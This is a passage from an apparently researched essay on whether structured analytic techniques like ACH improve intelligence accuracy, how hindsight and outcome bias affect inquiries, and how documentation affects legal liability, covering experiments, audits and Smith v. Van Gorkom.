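The dispute is hard to settle because the CIA did not say in its announcement which tradecraft standard each report had broken. The 2025 reviewers had cited dates, confidence levels and omitted evidence, so their critics could argue with them in detail. There is also no agreed test for political bias. Tetlock and Mellers pointed out in 2011 that no commission had clearly defined politicisation. Davis had proposed a definition in 2003 that counted a report as politicised if its authors distorted the facts on purpose, or conspicuously neglected sound tradecraft with a similar result. Under his definition, a critic who finds bad enough tradecraft does not have to prove a political motive.

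O'Neill expects analysts to respond by hedging, making fewer confident judgments and avoiding subjects that might bring trouble. As in the threshold example, they would demand more evidence before reporting anything unwelcome, but would be no better at telling true reports from false ones. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured whether it has come true. In *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, Myre (2026) reports critics' broader complaint that the president is dismantling much of what the agencies built after 9/11.

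According to the Washington Post, as cited in New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias*, the CIA retracted 17 of the reports outright, recalled two for revision, and planned to delete them from its databases. Policymakers would lose access to them, and the public can compare only the three that the CIA published with Directive 203.

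## Do the techniques make analysis more accurate, or only easier to defend?

Controlled trials have mostly found that ACH, one of the best-known structured techniques, does not make people's judgments more accurate. It leaves a record that others can check, and defenders of the techniques now base much of their case on that. Both sides in the disputes over the CIA's withdrawn reports assumed that good tradecraft matters, and experiments can test part of that assumption.

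### A prisoner from one of four tribes

The most direct trial took place during a training course at a British intelligence organisation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly divided 50 analysts, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months, into two groups of 25. One group had half a day's training in ACH just before the task, and the researchers asked them to apply all eight steps. The other group had the training after it and could use any approach they liked.

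Each analyst read about a man captured in an invented region called Zuma and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of its four tribes. The researchers told the analysts the size of each tribe, how common 12 features were in it, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and which of those features the man had. The last column below shows the correct answers, assuming the features are independent. The third column shows what the answers would be if the tribes were all the same size.

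| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from features alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The man's features fit the Acanda slightly better than any other tribe, but there are so few Acanda that he is much more likely to be a Conda. An analyst who forgets the tribes' sizes will get this wrong, and ACH has no step for considering them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work and found that only three of the 25 in the ACH group had used the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts.

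Both groups did badly. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the untrained analysts' totals averaged 154 and the ACH analysts' 177. The average error for each tribe was 21 percentage points in the untrained group and 26 in the ACH group, while random guessing would have produced an error of 33. The gaps between the groups were of medium size, but with so few people they could easily be due to chance. The accuracy data are compatible with ACH doing anything from reducing the error by two points to increasing it by 11. So the trial does not establish that ACH makes analysts worse, though it makes a large benefit unlikely. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts correctly named the Conda as the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers the researchers could score.

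ACH did help analysts judge the evidence. The ACH group's ratings of how useful each feature was for identifying the man's tribe had an average correlation of 0.68 with the features' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. But the ACH analysts who rated the evidence best were hardly more accurate about the tribes than the others, whereas in the untrained group the better raters made smaller errors. Mandel and colleagues suspect that analysts using ACH look carefully at each item but then combine the items by a poor rule, which counts evidence against a hypothesis and ignores evidence for it. The written work doesn't fit that explanation well, because only five of the 25 had relied on inconsistent evidence alone, and ten had skipped the sensitivity check. The trial therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, which may differ from ACH as Heuer described it.

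Mandel and colleagues improved accuracy much more by adjusting the analysts' estimates afterwards. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 120. Subtracting 5 from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25, the closest set of numbers that adds up to 100. This adjustment alone cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, 61 per cent below the original. Averaging such answers from three analysts achieved most of this further reduction.

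Part of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because giving every tribe 25 per cent would have produced an average error of 13.5, and a typical analyst did slightly worse than that even after the adjustment. The average of all 50 analysts' estimates did better. Averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which did not happen when the researchers averaged random numbers, so the analysts must have known something collectively that few of them could express alone. Mandel and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of real intelligence questions, in which Stastny and Lehner found that a classified prediction market, which pools many analysts' forecasts, was substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions.

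The Zuma task provided reliable information and exact figures, which analysts often lack. Mandel and colleagues see no compelling reason why ACH should do better on less clear problems than it did on this easy one. One possible reason is that Heuer wanted analysts to think of hypotheses they would otherwise have missed, and the Zuma task supplied all four.

### Smaller, larger and later trials

The favourable results are mostly older and come from small studies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2006) reported that an experiment published by Robert Folker in 2000 had found significant advantages for structured methods among military analysts. Artner and colleagues give a more mixed account, in which the method markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other. In a 24-person trial reported by Lehner and others in 2008, ACH reduced confirmation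 bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no experience of analysis. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with. A 2017 review by Coulthart called the evidence for ACH highly credible, but Mandel and colleagues reject that verdict because the studies were small and often lacked proper comparison groups.

Larger trials since then have been discouraging. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and found that ACH did not make their probabilities more coherent. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues) had 191 law students choose six questions to ask about a criminal suspect. Those who had learned about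 ACH chose no better than those who had read general information about bias, and both groups already preferred questions that might undermine the case against him.

The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that the usual ACH matrix, with hypotheses across the top, did not reduce confirmation bias, but a matrix with hypotheses down the left did. They also tested 62 Dutch military analysts and found that most showed no confirmation bias.

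In the most recent trial, published in April 2026, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) asked 159 people who knew how German courts assess witnesses to judge an accusation of child sexual abuse. The researchers told some participants that the defence had hired them and others that the accuser's side or the court had. Participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the accusation than those working for the accuser. Using ACH did not change this, nor did it change how credible people found the accusation. German experts already have to consider and reject alternative explanations, and the trial shows that ACH added nothing detectable to that habit. It leaves open how ACH would compare with having no method.

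A 2025 trial by Otzipka with 222 law students reportedly found no bias for ACH to correct, but the students who used ACH became more confident in their judgments of guilt. If that result holds up, it is worrying, because critics of defensive procedures would expect them to increase confidence without improving accuracy.

Several of these trials involved people who were not very biased, so they are weak tests of whether ACH could help an agency that has already made up its mind. ACH's disappointing record also does not mean that analysts' biases can't be corrected. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested most of the national risk analysts in one European country in 2025 and found that training in how to avoid bias reduced it.

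### What does "consistent" mean?

Mandel and Tetlock, writing with Welton Chang and Elissabeth Berdini, make the broader criticism that the techniques target bias but neglect noise, the random variation between analysts who look at the same evidence (summarised in Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*).

A technique that removes bias can still make estimates less accurate if it makes analysts' answers vary more. Suppose, as an invented example, that the evidence justifies a probability of 50 per cent. Unaided analysts say 60 on average, a bias of 10 points, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20. Their mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation, or 100 + 400 = 500. Now suppose a technique removes the bias, but its extra steps leave more room for analysts to do things differently, and the standard deviation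 grows to 25. The mean squared error rises to 625. If unaided analysts' errors were independent, averaging four of their answers would leave the bias unchanged but divide the squared standard deviation by four, reducing the mean squared error to 200.

ACH can add noise because analysts have to decide whether each item of evidence is "consistent" with each hypothesis, and Mandel and colleagues point out that the method never clearly defines the term. It could refer to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a sense that the two go together. In the invented analyst's matrix, one cell records whether satellite images of a quiet test site are consistent with hidden preparations. She wrote C because she had put the chance of seeing a quiet site at 80 per cent if preparations were hidden. A colleague who thought hidden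 preparations very unlikely beforehand might still think so after seeing the images, and write I. Changing that cell would break the tie in her matrix and leave "no test planned" as the only winner, though both analysts had followed the rules they were given. A British defence ministry handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which would remove the ambiguity if everyone followed it.

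Analysts who agree on the meaning can still disagree about degree. In the version of ACH that the British analysts learned, an inconsistent item scores −1 and a highly inconsistent one −2, and the method treats the hypothesis with the total closest to zero as the most likely. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. The analysts differ only in how readily they give a −2.

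| Analyst | Total for A | Total for B | Likelier hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes −2 readily | −5 | −6 | A |
| Writes −2 sometimes | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| Rarely writes −2 | −5 | −3 | B |

(The paper reverses the rankings in the top and bottom rows, but its point still holds.) Three people who see the evidence in nearly the same way reach three different conclusions, each backed by a tidy matrix. Noise also occurs within one person's work. Dhami and colleagues judged that only one of the 25 ACH analysts had applied the scoring rule consistently.

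### Warnings that push only one way

The other criticism is that analysts hear many warnings about overconfidence and few about underconfidence. An analyst who hears only that she is probably overconfident can respond by lowering her confidence in every judgment, without thinking further about the evidence. That makes her more accurate if she was overconfident and less accurate if she was not.

Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, so warning analysts about overconfidence could make their forecasts less accurate. Suppose that when an analyst says 70 per cent, the event happens 85 per cent of the time. Her average Brier score on those forecasts is 0.30. If such a warning makes her say 60 instead, her score worsens to 0.38. If she sees her past results and moves up to 80, it improves to 0.26. Warnings about confirmation bias could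 also backfire by leading analysts like the Dutch ones, most of whom were not biased, to second-guess sound conclusions.

The argument is plausible, but none of the trials described here measured whether warnings cause people to overcorrect. Analysts might be underconfident for other reasons, such as fear of being blamed for a confident mistake. Whatever the cause, an agency needs to know whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it tells them to adjust.

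Heuer did not think ACH needed this kind of testing. In August 2010, when members of the International Association for Intelligence Education discussed testing the method experimentally, he replied that common sense was enough to show that weighing inconsistent evidence and starting from several hypotheses instead of one would generally improve analysis. "Do we really need an empirical analysis of these two points?" he asked. He added that if a test did not replicate exactly how the agencies use ACH, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment".

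Heuer had a point about realism, since law students and invented tribes are very different from the people and problems in an intelligence agency. But he had built his career on showing that experienced analysts trust ideas that merely seem right, and he did not apply that warning to his own ideas. His standard would also be hard for any experiment to meet, because analysts do not use ACH in one exact way. Both of his claims can be true even if the whole procedure does not work, as the British analysts showed when they judged the evidence better but did not judge the answer any better.

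### Can reviewers grade the record?

A record might still be useful if reviewers could use it to tell good reasoning from bad. Marcoci and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the scale that ODNI's reviewers use to apply Directive 203. They asked 41 postgraduate students with no intelligence training to grade 27 reports on eight of the nine tradecraft standards, with three students grading each report. The students' agreement was poor, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 means the scores don't reflect differences between the reports at all and 1 means the raters agree perfectly.

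In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on grades for a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.61, which counts as good. The correlation between the students' grades and those of more experienced evaluators also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that reviewers should work in teams, because a single rater remained unreliable even after practice.

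The improvement may be smaller than it looks. For the second experiment, the researchers chose the 13 reports that had produced the least agreement in the first, and extreme results tend to become less extreme on a second try, even without training. The students who practised together also graded the same report afterwards, so they may have learned to agree with each other without learning a standard that another group would share. The 0.61 figure comes from only ten reports, and the data are compatible with anything from no agreement to very strong agreement.

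Practice helped students agree about how well reports expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives. They still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the logic of the argument and the accuracy of the judgments, which probably matter more to a policymaker. ODNI's reviewers, however, have far more experience, and two of them agree on each evaluation before a third checks it.

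Van Gelder, whose research group produced the reports that the students graded, argues that the scale has deeper problems. Some standards cover several things at once, so a report that describes its sources carefully but never mentions its methods is hard to score. Others overlap, since good logical argument usually involves considering alternatives. Raters in a later study by his group said the scale encouraged box-ticking. A tired reviewer might check that a report separates evidence from assumptions somewhere, without asking whether it does so correctly.

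Adding up the grades makes things worse, because a report that scores zero for logic but is otherwise excellent still gets 21 out of 24 (eight of the standards are worth up to three points each). The accuracy standard carries no points, and its three levels (unclear, conditioned and unconditioned) seem to describe how firmly a report states its conclusions rather than whether they turned out to be right. Multiplying the grades would penalize bad logic, but a brilliant report with no chart would also score zero. Van Gelder does not know whether ODNI calculates totals, but he expects managers to be tempted to.

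### The value of a traceable argument

Kristian Gustafson, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University who has advised the British government, thinks critics have misunderstood what the techniques are for. Writing for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, he calls them thinking tools whose main value is making reasoning better, clearer and easier to defend, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. A commander who can see an assessment's assumptions, evidence and rejected alternatives can decide how far to rely on it. He argues that undisciplined intuition cannot be audited. A written assessment also lets an organisation find out later where the reasoning went wrong and improve.

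This is a serious argument, and the accuracy trials do not refute it. Military commanders and ministers are responsible for decisions based on other people's analysis, so they have good reason to want more than a confident answer. The CIA's reviewers in 2025 could check the disputed clause about Putin because the analysts had recorded what they relied on.

Gustafson also argues that structured methods reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, which is a claim about accuracy. He suggests they may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine while French and German analysts did not. But this single case cannot show that the methods made the difference, because the countries also had different sources and different assumptions about Russia.

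In a pilot study that RAND published in 2017, Artner and colleagues partly tested the claim that structured papers show readers more alternatives. They reviewed 29 CIA assessments, 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, and 14 products of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates. Structured techniques were central to about a quarter of the 63 documents. Those documents tended to separate assumptions from judgments better and generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes, while most of the others assumed that current trends would continue.

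Some of that advantage is almost automatic, because many of the structured papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper written around several scenarios will naturally discuss several outcomes. In one of the samples, most of the scenario papers did not explain how the scenarios were developed, so the reader could see the alternatives but not the reasoning, which Gustafson values most. The reviewers could not compare the papers' accuracy, and the techniques they describe do not include ACH. Artner and colleagues presented the pilot as a demonstration of how the agencies could evaluate their methods, not as a verdict on the methods. Artner later said that the agencies had not paid for a continuation.

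Other practitioners value the techniques for producing insight, meaning an idea that changes how a policymaker sees a problem, but doubt that any procedure can replace expertise. Researchers have barely tested whether the techniques produce insight. The closest attempt may be a pair of studies in which 27 junior engineers used either ACH or one of two other techniques. Dhami and colleagues report that those using ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses.

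In the Zuma trial, analysts trained in ACH produced more defensible records than untrained analysts but were no more likely to pick the right tribe. Twenty-three of the 25 ACH analysts listed all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts, and 15 tested how sensitive their conclusions were, compared with one untrained analyst. A reviewer applying Directive 203 would probably have preferred the ACH group's papers. However, Dhami and colleagues classed nine of the 25 ACH analysts as inconsistent in their final conclusions, compared with none of the 16 untrained analysts they could assess. When a conclusion does not follow from the matrix, someone who audits the matrix learns little about how the analyst reached it.

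Whether agencies learn from their records is also largely untested. Gustafson rightly says that analysts need feedback to improve, and a traceable argument makes detailed feedback possible if somebody compares the argument with what happened. Artner and colleagues found that the American agencies' evaluation programmes graded individual papers for quality but did not try to assess whether the analysis had been accurate.

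## Does knowing the outcome distort inquiries, and does a record guard against it?

Knowing the outcome distorts how people judge past decisions, though probably by less than the best-known experiments suggest. A record made at the time helps by showing what the decision maker knew. It does not stop readers from thinking the outcome was easier to foresee than it was, and it sometimes gives them more to hold against the person who wrote it.

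In the invented case, the members of the inquiry read the analyst's matrix after the nuclear test. Hindsight bias would make them overestimate how foreseeable the test was. Outcome bias would make them think worse of her decision because it turned out badly, even if they agreed with her about the odds.

### Guessing how a war ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four ways it could have ended. One group estimated the probability of each ending without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that presented one of the endings as true. The sentence was false for three of those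 four groups.

Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know the ending. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who believed the reported ending had happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

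Knowing the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. In one class, students who read that the British won gave more weight to British officers having "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than those who read that the Gurkhas won or who read no ending. Similarly, members of an inquiry who know that a country has tested a nuclear weapon may give more weight to its ruling party's manifesto than an analyst could reasonably have given it before the test.

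Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than people who did not know it. Another experiment came closer to the work of an inquiry, because students had to guess what uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

### Good decisions with bad results

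To study outcome bias separately, experimenters have to tell people the odds, so that the result cannot change their view of what was likely. Baron and Hershey did this with medical decisions in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate.

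Twenty students rated decisions like this one from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with instructions to judge the quality of the thinking. The decision to operate scored 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the result was good. The design probably understated the effect, because each student rated both versions and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

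Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether they ought to consider the result. Seven said no, and the eighth was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not considered it, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

In another experiment, the students judged simple bets, knowing that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the medical experiment with 692 people, had different people judge the successes and the failures, and also found that results affected the ratings.

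### A drawbridge in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight in something closer to an official investigation. They had 76 Stanford students watch slides and listen to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could jam under the bridge and flood the land upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the rule the students had to apply, the city should pay for the operator only if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10 per cent.

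Some students attended a planning hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should hire an operator. Others sat as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent in not hiring one. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both settings. Of the planners, 24 per cent would have hired an operator, but 57 per cent of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so.

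The gap in verdicts makes the bias look larger than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski report the average estimates of students on each side of the decision, which imply that the planners put the yearly chance of a flood at about 9 per cent overall and the jurors at about 13 per cent. The difference is small, but the two figures fall on either side of the 10 per cent line. Many real decisions are also close calls, where a slight bias can make a reasonable choice look negligent.

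Kamin and Rachlinski tried to correct the bias by having the judge warn half of the jurors about hindsight and ask them to think of ways events could have gone differently. The city's lawyer made a similar appeal to them. This did not work, as 56 per cent of these jurors found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of the others. In earlier experiments that had reduced the bias, participants had to write down reasons why something else might have happened, which is harder to skip than imagining it.

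The students judged alone, without the discussion a real jury has, and a trial may make people more inclined to blame than a planning meeting does. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that the planners may have been the biased ones, since people may underestimate a danger they have never seen. The evidence in the case gives that idea little support, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the bridge.

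### How big is the bias?

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. After one of the failures, reported in 2025, the researchers suggested that the original experiment has low replicability.

The older pooled analyses support a modest effect of knowing the outcome. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, about the same size. With an effect of that size, about 65 in 100 people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not.

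Hindsight bias may affect inquiries more than these averages suggest, because inquiries investigate the most serious failures and legal researchers have found that the bias grows with the severity of the harm. Professional training offers some protection at best. Hastie and Viscusi found judges less susceptible than jurors, but Rachlinski and two colleagues later found the bias in judges too. A 2023 article from Baylor Law School reports that studies of trials generally find instructions to jurors largely ineffective against it. In 1995, Kamin and Rachlinski cited earlier experiments in which alerting people to the bias did not reduce it, and they knew of no technique that removed it completely.

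### How inquiries produce paperwork

An inquiry can learn how things looked at the time from documents or from people's memories, and hindsight distorts memories too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. If people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had, and if they believed it had not, they remembered giving it a lower one. An official could therefore tell an inquiry in good faith that she had been worried all along when she had not. Investigators have good reason to trust a dated document more than a memory.

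But investigators who rely on documents can easily assume that if nobody recorded a consideration, nobody thought of it. The surgeon David Feldman recalls that doctors in training were taught, and probably still are, that "if you don't document it, it didn't happen". Candello's *National Study Highlights the Magnitude of Clinical Documentation Errors on Malpractice Risk* (2024) covers more than 65,000 American malpractice cases closed between 2014 and 2023. A fifth of them involved a documentation failure, and documentation problems more than doubled the odds that the patient would receive a payment. If a claim would otherwise have had a one in three chance of payment, doubling the odds would raise that to one in two.

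Documentation failures don't account for all of that increase. COPIC's *Tipping the Scales* notes that they were also associated with severe injury and death, which probably make payment more likely whatever the file contains. Candello belongs to the organisation that insures Harvard's hospitals, and it has an interest in well-kept files.

The natural response to a missing document is to require a new form, but inquiries are badly placed to tell whether the form would help. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions to examine decisions that turned out well. Suppose that a local authority handles 1,000 child protection cases, that 300 of the files have no written risk assessment, and that the assessments make no difference to the children's safety. If ten of the children die, about three of their files will have no assessment. The inquiries into those three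 deaths will find the assessment missing and recommend that staff always complete one. The other seven will find assessments that turned out to be wrong and may well recommend longer ones. No inquiry will examine the cases of the 297 or so children who had no assessment and came to no harm.

New procedures also suit the governments that commission inquiries. Kuipers and Brändström's *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises* cites a comparison of 15 crises in which expert committees or senior lawyers ran most of the inquiries. Those inquiries concentrated on regulation, management and culture, and were less likely to end political careers than inquiries run by legislators.

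### Child protection in England

English child protection had gone through this cycle for decades. Sidebotham's *What do Serious Case Reviews achieve?* traces the first formal procedures for cooperation between agencies to the inquiry into the death of seven-year-old Maria Colwell in 1973. Later deaths led to more inquiries. In June 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review the system. She began *The Munro Review of Child Protection* by saying that her first aim was to understand why earlier well-intentioned reforms had brought less improvement than people expected.

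Munro's final report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011), traced the growth of procedure to successive inquiries. The government acknowledged in *A child-centred system* (Department for Education, 2011) that individual tragedies had prompted reviews and calls for action, and that rulebooks had expanded in response. Munro complained in *Child protection must focus on the child, not on rules and targets* (2011) that the pursuit of targets and regulations had too often made the system lose sight of the child's welfare.

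The history shows where the rules came from but does not show that each one was useless. Few people would want to return to the time before the Colwell inquiry, when agencies had no formal way of working together. Munro objected to the rules' combined effect. According to Community Care, reforms that made sense separately had unintended consequences in combination. An inquiry into a single death is unlikely to reveal those consequences.

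Munro also proposed a way for reviewers to guard against hindsight. At the time, each area's Local Safeguarding Children Board commissioned a serious case review after a child died or suffered serious harm and abuse or neglect was suspected. Munro recommended that reviewers focus less on what front-line staff did and more on why they did it, including the organisational pressures that made good work difficult, and that they also identify what helped staff to work well. A reviewer who asks why a social worker missed a visit has to find out what else she was dealing with that week, and so has to see the case as she saw it.

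This requires reviewers to look for reasons rather than just warning them about hindsight, so it may work better than the judge's instructions did in the drawbridge experiment. But reviewers still know that the child came to harm, since that is why they have the file. They may also struggle to get honest answers. Resodihardjo (2023), in *Blame Games*, points out that people who fear dismissal are less inclined to discuss what went wrong. In *Munro Review of Child Protection published*, the University of Edinburgh notes that it is still unclear how far Munro's recommendations led to real changes.

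### Does the record protect the person who wrote it?

Jurors in the drawbridge experiment had a record, a memorandum in which a city commission described the danger of flooding and recommended that the city consider employing an operator through the winter. The memorandum may have hurt the city, because it proved that officials had known about the risk. The jurors had no document in which the city explained why it had decided against the operator.

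Backof (2015), in *The Impact of Audit Evidence Documentation on Jurors' Negligence Verdicts*, varied the reasoning documented by auditors who had failed to catch a misstatement in a company's accounts. Jurors were more likely to find the auditors negligent when the audit papers showed that they had considered alternative ways of treating the item in the accounts, because the misstatement then looked more foreseeable. But jurors awarded lower damages if the papers also linked each risk to the work the auditors had done to address it, because the auditors then seemed to have complied more fully with professional standards.

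This is awkward for analysis of competing hypotheses because its central step is to write down the alternatives. The invented analyst's third column shows that she had thought of hidden preparations. A colleague who never thought of them would have left less evidence against himself, though his analysis would have been worse. Backof's second result suggests that the analyst also needed to record what she did about that possibility, such as asking for satellite images of other sites.

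Good work also protects auditors less than one might expect. In four experiments, Maksymov and Nelson (2017), in *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*, found that jurors based their view of what a prudent auditor should have done partly on the audit in front of them, so a more thorough audit raised the standard the auditor had to meet. Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that the consequences of an audit failure can also change the standard that jurors apply.

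An experiment with 71 mock jurors may explain why records do so little. In *Outcome information and the evaluation of auditor performance* (Wermert, 2002), knowing the outcome changed how jurors interpreted and weighed the evidence. These changes affected their ratings of the auditors, but how well they remembered the evidence did not. A record mostly preserves evidence, so it helps with memory more than with interpretation or weighing.

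According to *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality* (2021), a main aim of American regulators' Auditing Standard No. 3 was nevertheless to reduce auditors' exposure to lawsuits by requiring better records. A related experiment on the same standard found that people thought more highly of an audit when the auditors had documented evidence that did not fit their conclusion. The documentation had no further effect on how responsible people held the auditors for the failure. Pursuing the inconsistent evidence at all did the most to reduce the damages.

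A written record might at least protect its author from her own hindsight bias. This is partly why scientists often preregister their studies, recording their predictions and methods before they see the results. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results had seemed afterwards. *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, by Rubin, reports that these ratings had almost no correlation with preregistration (−0.01). This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the researchers chose whether to preregister and rated their own surprise. They may also have had little hindsight bias to correct.

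### Is it evasive to want a record?

Someone who expects biased judges has good reason to want a record, even an imperfect one. She has a reason to want one even if her judges are perfectly rational because, as Baron and Hershey point out, people who don't know what a decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision.

Suppose half of an agency's analysts are careful and miss 20 per cent of surprise events, and the other half are careless and miss 60 per cent. After a miss, an inquiry with no other information should put the chance that the analyst was careless at 75 per cent. A careful analyst would be right to find that unfair, and to want a file that could show the work was done carefully.

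How much the file should count depends on how easily a careless analyst could produce one like it. If an inquiry is initially 75 per cent sure that an analyst was careless, and every careful analyst keeps a good file but half of the careless ones do too, a good file should lower that figure only to 60 per cent. If just one careless analyst in ten keeps a good file, the figure should fall to 23 per cent. A form that anyone can complete in five minutes therefore does little to clear the honest people who fill it in.

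Fischhoff thought it "both unfair and self-defeating" to punish people for errors in fallible systems without admitting that the systems are fallible and trying to improve them. Keeping a record to guard against such punishment is self-protection but hardly evasion. It becomes evasion when the author leaves out doubts and alternatives that could later count against her. She might be tempted to do so because the jurors in Backof's study were harder on auditors for having written down their alternatives.

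## When does the law reward a documented process, and when does it punish one?

American law tends to reward a documented process when the record shows that people informed themselves before deciding, and to punish one when the record shows that they knew about a danger and did nothing about it. Jurors in an experiment were harder on auditors who wrote down their alternatives, and companies have had similar experiences in real courts. Much of the law on what company leaders must record comes from Delaware, where most large American companies register.

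### What directors have to show

In Delaware, the business judgment rule presumes that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. A shareholder who sues over a bad decision has to overcome that presumption. *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* explains that judges look at how reasonably the board reached its decision and do not second-guess the decision itself. This is close to pure process accountability. Directors can lose a great deal of the company's money on a risky decision and owe nothing, provided they looked into it properly and had no personal stake in it.

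Directors must consider all the important information reasonably available to them before making a decision. If they are grossly negligent in doing so, they lose the protection of the business judgment rule, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in 1985 in a decision that startled American directors.

Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, and was close to retirement. In September 1980 he suggested to the investor Jay Pritzker that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had chosen that price by asking whether a buyer could borrow most of it and repay the loan from the company's cash flow, not by estimating what Trans Union was worth.

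Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting on a day's notice, told almost nobody what it was about, and described the deal for 20 minutes. The directors had no documents to study. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the beginning of the range of fair prices, and nobody asked him why. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

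In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Horsey wrote for a 3–2 majority that the directors had been grossly negligent, even though the $55 a share they accepted was 45 per cent above the market price. They believed that the market undervalued Trans Union, so they could not use the market price to judge whether $55 was fair, and they had no other valuation. Horsey did not require an outside opinion and said that directors could rely on their own managers' valuation if it had a sound basis, but these directors had never asked for one.

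The lack of paperwork also made it hard for the directors to prove their claim that they had approved the sale on the conditions that Trans Union could accept a better offer and could share private information with rival bidders. Neither condition appeared in the minutes, the notes of the meeting or the board's resolution, and the directors never produced the agreement as it stood that day. The majority concluded that the directors had no rational basis for thinking they had reserved those rights.

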